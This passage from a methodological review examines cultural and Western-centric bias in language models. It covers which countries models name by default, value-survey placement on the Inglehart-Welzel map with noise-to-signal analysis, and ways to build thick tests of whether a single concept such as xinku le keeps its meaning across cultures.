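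A better test uses questions whose correct answer depends on the country. Seminar slides from AAMT (2025), the Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation, describe 49 such questions in English and Japanese. One is about the month the school year starts, which is April in Japan and, according to the slides, September in the United States. The researchers asked in Japanese about "the home country" and tracked the probability of both answers through the layers. In Llama, the American answer always appeared first.

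This comes closer to showing a skew in content, since September is the wrong month in any language. But 49 handmade questions is a small sample, and an answer that appears in the middle layers and then disappears may not affect the output. To show an effect, researchers have to intervene, for instance by replacing the middle-layer state with one from another prompt and checking whether the final answer changes.

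*The Culture Within* (2026) starts from the premise that a model may encode a cultural norm without relying on it. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal states of Gemma 2 9B to predict which of 22 countries a cultural statement was about, with an F1 score of 53.2 out of 100, against 4.5 for guessing. Yet when a prompt gave no country, 33.1 percent of responses were closest to the United States and 26.9 percent to the United Kingdom. If a model already encodes information about Thailand but doesn't use it, adding more text about Thailand to the corpus might not fix the problem.

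### When the question names no country

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) study what models bring up by default. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 topics, such as "What values shape family life?", and translated them into 24 languages. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, to answer briefly and choose which place to discuss. They then used GPT-4o mini to extract the countries from every model's answers, including its own, with 98 percent accuracy on a sample of 264 answers.

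The most common choice by far was a country where the language of the question is official. Such countries made up between 43 percent (Command R) and 78 percent (GPT-4o mini) of the results. By contrast, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) found that GPT-4, when asked in nine languages other than English about songs, named none from the culture of the language. The tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence that models have improved.

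Among the remaining countries, Japan came first with about 13,300 mentions and the United States second with about 9,500. Japan led in five models and the United States in two, and they tied in Gemini. The study's title overstates this somewhat, since 13,300 mentions in some 253,000 answers is about 5 percent. Japan's rate was much higher in English, at 2,893 mentions in 10,560 answers, or about 27 percent, compared with 2,028 mentions for the United States.

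Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only, to find out when these preferences arise. They could also test several OLMo models after *supervised fine-tuning*, the part of post-training that uses example answers, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate stages of those models. They used normalized entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread across countries. It is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every answer names the same country.

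Base models often failed to name a usable country, so the raw counts are misleading. The last two columns below therefore give mentions per 100 answered questions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model and stage | Unanswered, of 1,320 | Evenness | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models, base | 243 | 0.73 | 28 | 14 |
| Average of eight models, post-trained | 13 | 0.65 | 26 | 26 |
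| OLMo 2 7B, base | 109 | 0.84 | 8 | 5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 252 | 0.63 | 49 | 12 |
| OLMo 2 7B, final | 53 | 0.64 | 45 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 608 | 0.74 | 26 | 5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 85 | 0.66 | 17 | 32 |
| Olmo 3 7B, final | 41 | 0.64 | 13 | 37 |

In both OLMo models, most of the concentration appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and later training did not undo it. Across the eight pairs, the models named more countries after post-training than before (an average of 149, up from 116), but most of these came up rarely.

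Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training increases the pull toward both Japan and the United States. After allowing for unanswered questions, the average across the eight pairs supports this only for Japan. The figure for the United States rose greatly in OLMo 2 7B and fell in Olmo 3 7B. Which country gains seems to depend on the post-training data, which the researchers did not examine.

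The comparison has other weaknesses. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so they received a different prompt with worked examples, which could explain some of the change. However, post-trained OLMo models still favored Japan and the United States when they got the base models' prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, evenness rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71, rather than falling. This is also a single study of mostly small models, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone treats the effect as established.

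### Trouble for "Western" and for "pretraining"

Japan came first when an English question left the country open, whereas one would expect the United States or Britain if English data simply made models Western. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern when models had to choose a successful country to write about. They chose Asian countries 57 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for humans.

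*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model's answer changed when the user added "I am from" and a country. Few changes would suggest that the model's default already suited that country. By this measure, the United States was not the closest country for any model tested, while China was the closest for Qwen-32B, which comes from a Chinese company.

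Other measures do show a skew toward the United States. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) found that most of eight models favored the United States on a values survey when the prompt named no culture. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors a model wrote when the prompt named a culture with those it wrote when the prompt named none. The default metaphors for time, death and freedom were closer to the American ones than to those for some other countries, but this was not true of every concept.

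These results conflict less than they seem to, because choosing an example is different from choosing a framework. A model might pick Japan and then explain Japanese family life using only the concepts of American sociology. English-language writers also often use Japan as the standard example of a distinctive culture, so the choice of Japan could itself be a Western habit, but this is a guess, and testing it would require evidence other than the country counts.

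The term "Western" also doesn't cover errors in which a model favors one country over others that share its language. *Location Not Found* (2026) distinguishes a bias toward the United States from a bias toward one region among those that share a language. In the data from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, Brazil received 6,199 of the 7,719 mentions of Portuguese-speaking countries in answers to Portuguese questions. Reducing the American share of the corpus would not solve the problem for someone in Angola who gets an answer about Brazil.

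The stage comparison also counts against pretraining as the sole explanation. OLMo 2 7B mentioned the United States in about 8 of every 100 answers after pretraining and 49 after supervised fine-tuning. An auditor who looked only at the pretraining corpus would have missed the stage that raised the rate most.

Post-training does not account for all of the skew, because the United States already led in six of the eight base models. Across the 24 languages, models also tended to name more countries when the language had a larger share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). *WikiOriginQA* (2026) reports that models answered more accurately when a fact came from an English article or had passed into English, although harder questions about the other facts could explain the gap.

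Post-training seems to affect some properties much more than others. Bayazit and colleagues saw little change in latent language, Nayeem and Rafiei found a wider preference for American spelling, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found a large change in which countries come up. One explanation is that post-training leaves most of what the model has learned in place and changes which of several possible answers it gives first. If so, a base model might describe neurasthenia in several ways, and its post-trained version might nearly always choose one. None of these studies tested a concept like neurasthenia.

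An auditor could test when the skew appears by putting the same questions about neurasthenia to a base model, copies of it saved earlier in training, and each post-trained version. The table shows how to interpret the possible results.

| Observation | Stage it points to | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus mostly treats neurasthenia as depression, but the base model keeps them apart | None yet; the skew in the data did not carry over | A test too blunt to detect the skew |
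| The base model already merges them, and does so more often as pretraining goes on | Pretraining | The wording of the test sentences |
| The base model keeps them apart, and the version after supervised fine-tuning merges them | Supervised fine-tuning | A different prompt format, or base answers too vague to classify |
| The model merges them only after training on preferences | The ranking of answers by people or other models | A general push toward short, confident answers |
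| Middle layers show English words, but the answer keeps the Chinese category | None; the model processes in English without distorting the concept | The logit lens exaggerating the role of English |
| Middle layers favor "depression", and replacing that internal state changes the answer | Not settled; the model uses the category, and saved copies could show when it began to | Side effects of the replacement |
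| Copies of one base model, post-trained on different examples, treat neurasthenia differently | Post-training | Other differences between the sets of examples |
| Copies of one base model merge them whatever the post-training examples | Probably pretraining | A skew shared by all the sets, for instance because one model wrote them |

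## Screening a model with value surveys and checking the result for noise

An auditor can compare stages of training only if the developer releases them. With a closed model, an auditor can do little except ask it questions. Researchers have mostly taken these questions from the World Values Survey, which has covered people's morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. They then place the model's answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised to chart countries by their values. Its horizontal axis runs from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which stress tolerance and personal freedom. Its vertical axis runs from *traditional* to *secular* values. Most Western democracies are at the top right.

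### From ten answers to a point on the map

The best-known use of the map is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, as follows:

1. They took the ten questions behind the map. These cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country, and the qualities children should learn.
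2. They told the model that it was "an average human being", asked each question, and repeated this with nine similar descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". (GPT-3 got only the first description.)
3. They *standardized* each answer, by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human answers spread. If the average were 4 and the standard deviation 3 (invented figures), an answer of 10 would become (10 − 4) / 3 = 2.
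4. They combined the ten standardized answers into two weighted sums. The weights came from *principal component analysis*, which finds the combinations of answers on which people differ most. Tao and colleagues ran it on 393,536 human responses.
5. They rescaled the two sums, PC1 and PC2, to match the published map:

$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

The two sums capture 39 percent of the variation in the human answers, so the map leaves out more than it keeps.

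GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, the farthest of the 107 countries and territories. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden and also farthest from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression values, but they varied more on the secular axis. Since the prompt asked for an average human being, and Finland's values are not typical of the world's population, these results are decent evidence of a skew in those models.

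In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used far more of the survey, with 262 variables and answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from a model they call only "GPT". For each nation, they correlated the average human answers with the model's to get a similarity score. The scores fell as a nation's cultural distance from the United States increased (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations with a known distance, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They correlated even more strongly with a nation's score on the UN's Human Development Index (r = 0.85), so the model's answers may have tracked wealth and schooling as much as anything specifically American.

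The model was most similar to the populations of the United States and Uruguay, but on some dimensions it resembled no human population. Atari and colleagues also gave it a sorting task, which bears more directly on categories. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

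OpenAI has since replaced all these models, but the lean toward self-expression has persisted. In June 2026 The Economist gave the survey to 25 frontier models, and *More biases of AI models* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the results at length. Most models were in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the chart, often farther out than the countries there. Grok was as self-expressive as the others but more traditional than nearly every country. Tunguz (2026) notes that on the same chart two DeepSeek models, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the secular axis. DeepSeek may have changed its training, or the measurement may be unreliable, and we can't tell which from the positions alone.

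### Twelve models and thirty wordings

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how unsteady models' survey answers are. They asked twelve models the same ten questions in May and July 2026 and built their map from the 88 countries with complete data. They asked each question with 30 different instructions, which gave ten descriptions of the respondent in neutral, friendly and "combative" tones. In the combative tone, the model was instructed to be blunt. The researchers also ran one neutral instruction ten times to measure random variation.

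The table gives each model's average position under the neutral tone. The last column shows the number of questions where noise exceeded signal, as defined below.

| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular (y) | Questions with more noise than signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
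| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

Llama 3.1 8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, did not answer the one on national pride. Neither could be placed on the map, because the weighted sums that determine a model's position need all ten answers. The other ten models all fell in the self-expression half.

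Nguyen and Ahmad call this a robust replication of the Western bias, but that is right only for the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis, four of the ten models fell on the traditional side, well away from Finland and Sweden, and two of the Qwen models scored too high on secular values to fit on the chart.

The positions are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. Nguyen and Ahmad standardized and analyzed country averages, while Tao and colleagues used individual answers. Country averages vary much less than individual answers, so the two maps have different scales even though both studies used the same rescaling formula. It therefore means little that GPT-4o's position, (3.66, 0.18), is near the reference point of (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier study.

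Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units, a distance comparable to that between countries on the same map. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11. Friendly and blunt tones both tended to push models further toward self-expression and secular values, so a researcher who happened to write a chatty prompt would get a more "Western" result.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

To judge each answer separately, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a *noise-to-signal ratio* for every model *m* and question *q*:

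$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much the model's answers vary across ten runs of the same prompt, and the second how much they vary across the 30 instructions. The one in the denominator measures how much the average answers vary between models. A ratio above 1 means that chance and wording together change the model's answer by more than the models typically differ from one another.

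In an invented example, a model answers the abortion question on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 across identical runs and 0.9 across instructions, and the standard deviation of all the models' average answers is 1.2. The ratio is (0.6 + 0.9) / 1.2 = 1.25, so a single answer from this model is a poor guide to how it differs from the others.

In the real data, the ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers, or 42 percent. The median was 0.87, and the worst was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. The abortion question was the least reliable overall, and the question about which qualities children should learn was the most reliable. Larger models were not always more reliable, since GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o mini under the same procedure. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that larger models may hedge or reword an answer in ways that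 the study's software counted as a different response, but they have no direct evidence for this.

The 42 percent depends partly on how the two kinds of noise are combined. Nguyen and Ahmad added them, which gives the highest possible total. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. The invented case then comes to 0.90 and passes. With the published figures, about 37 of the 117 pairs, roughly a third, would still be above 1 and too noisy to use, and GPT-4o would fail on three questions rather than six.

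A more serious limitation is that the "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. If all twelve models answered like Swedes, give or take a little noise, they would barely differ from each other and the ratio would be very high, but the skew would still be obvious. An auditor can therefore use the ratio to check whether the test can separate one model from another, but not whether models as a group differ from Jordanians. A high ratio is not evidence against such a difference. The two main results, that the models lean the same way on one axis and that the test is bad at ranking them, can both be true.

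A low ratio can also be misleading. The median ratio for the homosexuality question was only 0.57, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B gave the top score every time they answered. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered differently under 25 of 29 alternative instructions than it did under the first. Claude's ratio stayed below 1 because the models differ so widely on this question.

### Format, extrapolation and steering

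The noise also appears in surveys other than the ten questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on other surveys and examined three assumptions behind such tests.

One is *stability*, meaning that a model's answers stay the same when the format changes. Khan and colleagues took 180 opinion questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The average answer often shifted by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries. They also asked models to judge job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. Making a model explain itself before giving a rating changed its apparent preference between long-term and short-term thinking more than any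 other change they tried.

They tested *extrapolation*, meaning whether a model that resembles one culture on two dimensions also resembles it on the rest. They used the six cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and attitude to hierarchy. Groupings of countries based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so this is a reason to distrust short surveys in general rather than a defect of language models.

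*Steerability* means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a named country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries' answers were from each other. An optimized prompt cut this to 1.94. Tao and colleagues had more success with naming a country, though not for every country. The comparison may be harsher than it looks, because the human figures appear to be national averages. Such averages would be close together, and one real person answering in whole numbers would also be some way from all of them.

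Khan and colleagues also showed how easily a question's format can create a finding. In an earlier experiment, researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

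### Does this clear the training data?

Nguyen and Ahmad go beyond measuring noise and attribute the Western lean more to how researchers have used the survey than to the models' training data. They argue that if the training data were responsible, Chinese models should move toward China and an Arabic one toward the Arab world. But all four Chinese-developed models landed in the self-expression half, further into it than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

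They present this as a challenge to Tao and colleagues, whom they describe as blaming the training data. But Tao and colleagues listed skewed training data as only one of three possible causes, along with prompts in English and the values of an American development team.

The evidence is too weak to rule out the training corpus as an explanation. Every prompt was in English, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, so a Chinese model may have been drawing on whatever English text it had learned from. The four Chinese models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the two whose results fell outside the chart may simply be answering badly. Nguyen and Ahmad also don't report how much of these models' training text was Chinese.

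The result for AceGPT is even less informative. Its answer on national pride was missing, so Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a neutral value to give it a position. That put it nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They offer this position only as an illustration, and it should be treated as one. AceGPT also gave a usable answer on the importance of God under only four of the 30 instructions, and on happiness under only six. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the model as post-trained on Arabic, which leaves open how much of its pretraining was in English.

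Luther and Brown drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result. In their survey, based on Hofstede's dimensions, two DeepSeek models were the farthest from China's scores, by more than 40 points per dimension on average. They took this as a sign that models reflect their training data rather than their country of origin. Both conclusions are consistent with the results, so the position of Chinese models on a values chart doesn't show which is right.

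The survey and the training corpus can both be part of the explanation. Jordanians who speak English don't start answering like Finns when the survey is in English. If a model does, the likely reason is something it learned, and the prompt determines which part of that learning affects its answers.

The Economist's test provides better evidence that the training text affects a model's answers. It gave the same questionnaire to Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, which rated God as extremely important and put more weight on law and order than any of the frontier models did. But Talkie is only one model, and it presumably also differs from the others in size and post-training. The Economist also described work by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more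 the answers in its language favored the government compared with the answers in English.

Changing the language of a values survey has less consistent effects. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) kept the stated country the same and switched the prompt from English to the local language. Claude's answers became less individualist, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not change significantly. Both shifts were small, and naming a country had a much larger effect. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The answers varied by language, but they still matched WEIRD countries best and did not reproduce the moral differences between nations. English prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole skew.

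Nguyen and Ahmad can rule out the crude idea that a model holds the values of the country where its developer is based. It is still unclear how much of the lean comes from the corpus, post-training or the English prompts.

### A Western map

The map is an etic framework, and it is not neutral. The World Values Survey association explains that populations move from the lower left to the upper right as they become richer and better educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". *New World Values Survey* (2023), a press release from Welzel's university, Leuphana University Lüneburg, presented the latest map as evidence that positive moral development was continuing. On this theory, other countries are heading roughly to where the Nordic countries are now. An auditor can use the map without accepting the theory, but should know that "more Western" and "more advanced" are the same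 direction on it.

Some of the questions don't measure the same thing in every culture. A devout Buddhist might say that God is unimportant in her life and score as secular. Someone who values free speech highly may never sign a petition because signing is dangerous where they live. These are category fallacies of the kind Kleinman described, and they are built into the survey. The questions fit a language model even less well because, for example, it has no nationality to be proud of.

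A country's position is also an average, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites earlier research showing that values vary much more within countries than between them. A model far from Jordan's average might still answer like many people in Amman.

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it will respond to someone who wants advice. One alternative is to study ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed the values expressed in 300,000 real conversations and compared them by model and language.

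Even a perfectly reliable value score would not show whether a model understands a concept. None of the ten questions mentions illness or grief. A model could match China's position exactly and still record Mrs. Lin's neurasthenia as depression. Another model could explain the dispute over her diagnosis correctly even if it answered every question like a Swede.

### Checks before reporting a score

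A value survey is still a cheap way to spot a model that deserves closer study. Before publishing a score, an auditor should at least do the following:

- Fix the questions, instructions, models and rules for unusable answers in advance, and publish them. Khan and colleagues recommend this because it is so easy to find a format that produces the desired result.
- Keep the survey's own wording. Nguyen and Ahmad at one point rephrased the question about God to get around AceGPT's refusals, and it became the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording lowered this to 0.95.
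- Vary everything else that should not matter, including the tone, the description of the respondent and the order of the options. Try a neutral option as well.
- Run each prompt at least ten times with random sampling switched on. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded no variation between identical runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because of how they had to query it, so its ratios are minimum values.
- Count refusals for each question and don't fill them in. If one of the ten answers is missing, report the other nine and leave the model off the map.
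- Publish the noise-to-signal ratio for each question, and draw the model's position as an area rather than a point. Nguyen and Ahmad advise against interpreting any question with a ratio above 1, which would remove a median of four out of ten. The remaining answers no longer give a position on the map, because its weights assume all ten.
- Match the signal to the claim. The spread between models is the right comparison for "this model is more self-expressive than that one", but "closer to Sweden than to Jordan" needs the spread between countries.
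- Ask the questions in the languages of the people who will use the model as well as in English, and have a bilingual reader check that each translation still asks the same thing.

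## Testing whether a single concept keeps its meaning

Mandarin speakers say *xinku le* to acknowledge somebody's hard work, and a model may translate it as "good job". Hsieh and Lian (2026) distinguish four uses of the phrase in *Language Unalignability*. The situations and translations below are invented to illustrate them.

| Use | Situation | Uniform translation | Translation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
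| Superior to subordinate | A manager passes the desk of someone who has stayed until ten | Good job | Thank you for staying so late |
| Between peers | Two nurses finish a night shift | Good job | That was a long one |
| Service encounter | A customer takes a parcel from a courier in the rain | Good job | Thanks for coming out in this |
| Irony | A man arrives after his friends have carried all the furniture | Good job | You must be exhausted |

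Suppose these four sentences are part of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), and the reference translation for each is "good job". Common scoring programs count how many characters or words match the reference, so a model that writes "good job" four times gets full marks, while one that writes the translations in the last column scores far lower.

A benchmark with one reference per sentence can miss this loss, but Hsieh and Lian slightly overstate the problem when they argue that such a benchmark can never detect it. The uniform answer would score badly if the references came from the last column. The benchmark misses the loss when the references also translate the phrase the same way every time, which is likely if nobody paid for translators to consider each situation.

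### Thin and thick tests

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to explain the difference between thin and thick description. A thin description records that an eyelid closed, while a thick one explains whether the person was signaling to an accomplice, parodying someone else's wink or rehearsing one. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz adopted the idea for fieldwork. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) includes people's own explanations of what they do in thick description, which brings it close to what anthropologists call emic.

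Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to AI in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They held workshops where 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India judged AI-generated images of their own cultures. The participants considered much more than accuracy, and drew on social knowledge that an outside rater would lack. The study supports asking insiders, but it doesn't show how models handle words because it concerned images.

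For text, Vo and Koyejo (2025), in *CURE*, describe three kinds of test:

- A *thin* test asks for a judgment without context, as a values survey does.
- A *thin-with-context* test describes a person and a situation but still accepts a bare yes or no.
- A *thick* test also requires an explanation of two to four sentences, which a grader scores.

Vo and Koyejo gave ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3, 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with and without explanations. GPT-5 graded the explanations from 0 to 1. The models scored only 0.40 to 0.55 on *coverage*, which measures whether an explanation contains the essential parts of a social norm. They often left out parts of the norm even when they judged the behavior correctly.

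Vo and Koyejo conclude that tests without explanations overestimate cultural competence. The coverage scores support this, but the yes-or-no answers are less clear, because models scored higher when they also had to explain themselves (0.74 against 0.67 on a measure that gives each type of answer equal weight). The grading is another weakness, because GPT-5's scores were compared with those of three human annotators (correlations of 0.72 to 0.81), who can't be insiders to all 145 countries in one of the datasets.

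### What the common benchmarks measure

MMLU is a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, and developers often test other languages with machine translations of it. A question about American law still tests knowledge of American law after translation into Hausa. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had annotators examine 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject. They found that 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5 percent were tagged Western.

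The 28 percent probably leaves out many questions that rely on Western categories. The annotators classed every sampled question in the subject Clinical Knowledge as culturally neutral. They were looking for questions that require knowledge of a particular place, and a question about the symptoms of a disorder doesn't seem to require it if the reader assumes that the disorder exists everywhere. Kleinman and the psychiatrists in Hunan disagreed about that assumption.

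*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses questions written from scratch to test everyday facts, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. Its 52,600 question-answer pairs cover 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, with answers from people who grew up there. The models it tested averaged 79.22 percent on short questions about the United States in English and 12.18 percent on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. The models' poor command of Amharic may explain much of that gap, because in the less-resourced languages they did better when the same questions were in English.

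*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of customs in 45 regions with 1,696 questions, including the one about Chinese utensils. OpenAI's o1 got 89.6 percent right as multiple choice. Ignoring the question and picking the option whose embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) was closest to that of the country's name got 40.4 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In a harder version, a model had to judge each of the four options true or false and get all four right, and o1 fell to 61.4 percent. Much of that fall comes from requiring four correct judgments, because a model that is right on 88.5 percent of single judgments gets all four right about 61 percent of the time if its errors are independent.

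Models averaged 49.6 percent on questions with one correct answer and 20.9 percent on those with several. This result is more relevant to concepts because *xinku le* also has several correct uses, and a model that reproduces only one will miss the others.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a thick test. It collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and native speakers rated models' free-text answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The questions cover social norms, opinions and proverbs as well as facts. But each answer gets one overall rating, so a rater could give a polite, well-informed answer an 8 even if it replaced a local concept with a Western one.

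None of these benchmarks asks repeatedly about the same concept in different situations.

### Building a test for one concept

An auditor can build such a test in five steps.

1. *Choose a term whose use is well documented.* Both scholars and ordinary speakers should have left a record of how they use it. *Shenjing shuairuo* qualifies, and so does Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy. If the only evidence for a term's meaning is a list of "untranslatable words", nobody can settle what counts as a correct answer. The auditor should write down each accepted use, who accepts it and when. For example, the Mandarin word *qing* now means "feeling", but Hsieh and Lian note that in classical texts it mainly meant "circumstance" or "the true state of affairs".

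2. *Have native experts write situations in which the term does and does not apply.* The most useful come in pairs that differ in one detail. In one, a student studies all night and fails; in the other, a student passes without opening a book. *Xinku le* would suit the first student and "good job" the second. Other native speakers then answer without seeing the experts' key. Chiu and colleagues dropped questions unless at least four of five annotators agreed, which is sensible for facts about utensils. For a contested concept, the auditor should keep the disagreements and mark them as such, because a model that presents one side as settled has made the very mistake the test is looking for.

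3. *Check any translated questions.* In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), native speakers judge whether an English translation of a culture-specific question preserves the meaning well enough for someone to answer it from the English alone. If it doesn't, the model's wrong answer may be the translator's fault.

4. *Give the model four tasks in separate conversations.* It should define the term, decide whether it applies in each situation, explain how it differs from its usual English gloss, and translate sentences containing it into English and back. In a single conversation, the definition could serve as a hint for the other tasks.

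5. *Have people who do not know which model answered score the results.* *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) offers a simple pattern. Three native speakers of Urdu rated translations labeled only System A to J, in an order shuffled separately for each rater.

The fourth task includes *back-translation*, which means translating a text back into its original language. Its results are easy to misread. In *M-GATE* (2026), the same model translates each sentence in both directions, so the result reflects both steps. If "good job" comes back as *gan de hao*, "well done", the loss is visible. But *shenjing shuairuo* can become "neurasthenia" and return unchanged, regardless of how the model represents the illness. A different translator should therefore translate the English back, and a bilingual rater should read the intermediate English.

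The method is still useful for finding weak spots. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) evaluates recent models on sentences chosen to be difficult. On average, only 35.3 percent of translations of idioms and cultural metaphors reached the quality threshold, compared with 54.8 percent for conceptual and abstract nuance.

### An invented example

Suppose a model gives 20 answers about *xinku le*, five for each task, and two raters mark each answer as a pass or a fail. All the numbers are invented.

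| Task | Passes from rater A | Passes from rater B | Answers on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the term | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Apply it to situations | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Tell it from "good job" | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Translate out and back | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 17 |

The model passes every time on definitions but only 13 out of 30 times, or 43 percent, on the other tasks. It would have scored perfectly on a test of definitions alone.

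Before trusting these figures, the auditor should check how far the raters agree beyond chance. A common statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, which is 3 answers out of 20, or 0.15. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement one would expect if the same 40 marks (23 passes and 17 fails) fell on the answers at random:

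$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 23 \times 17}{40 \times 39} = 0.501 \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.501} = 0.70$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By the usual convention, 0.80 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too weak even for tentative conclusions, so 0.70 is barely adequate. The 0.70 is also based on only 20 answers, so it could easily have been higher or lower.

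Agreement between raters varies widely across studies. Guo and colleagues report alphas of 0.84 to 0.92. *Be My Cheese?* (2026), a study of culturally nuanced translation, reports values from about 0.36 to 0.59 depending on the model, with 0.44 for cultural concepts. Guo and colleagues' alphas are probably higher partly because their raters compared answers from nine models of very different quality. Raters can more easily agree that one answer is terrible and another excellent than agree on how to rank several decent ones.

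Low agreement may also mean that the raters belong to groups that use the word differently. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) describes a design that can reveal such differences by comparing groups. Its 16 raters were Chinese and Japanese, half of them graduate students and half professors. For neurasthenia, an auditor might recruit mainland psychiatrists, practitioners of Chinese medicine and former patients, and report each group's scores separately.

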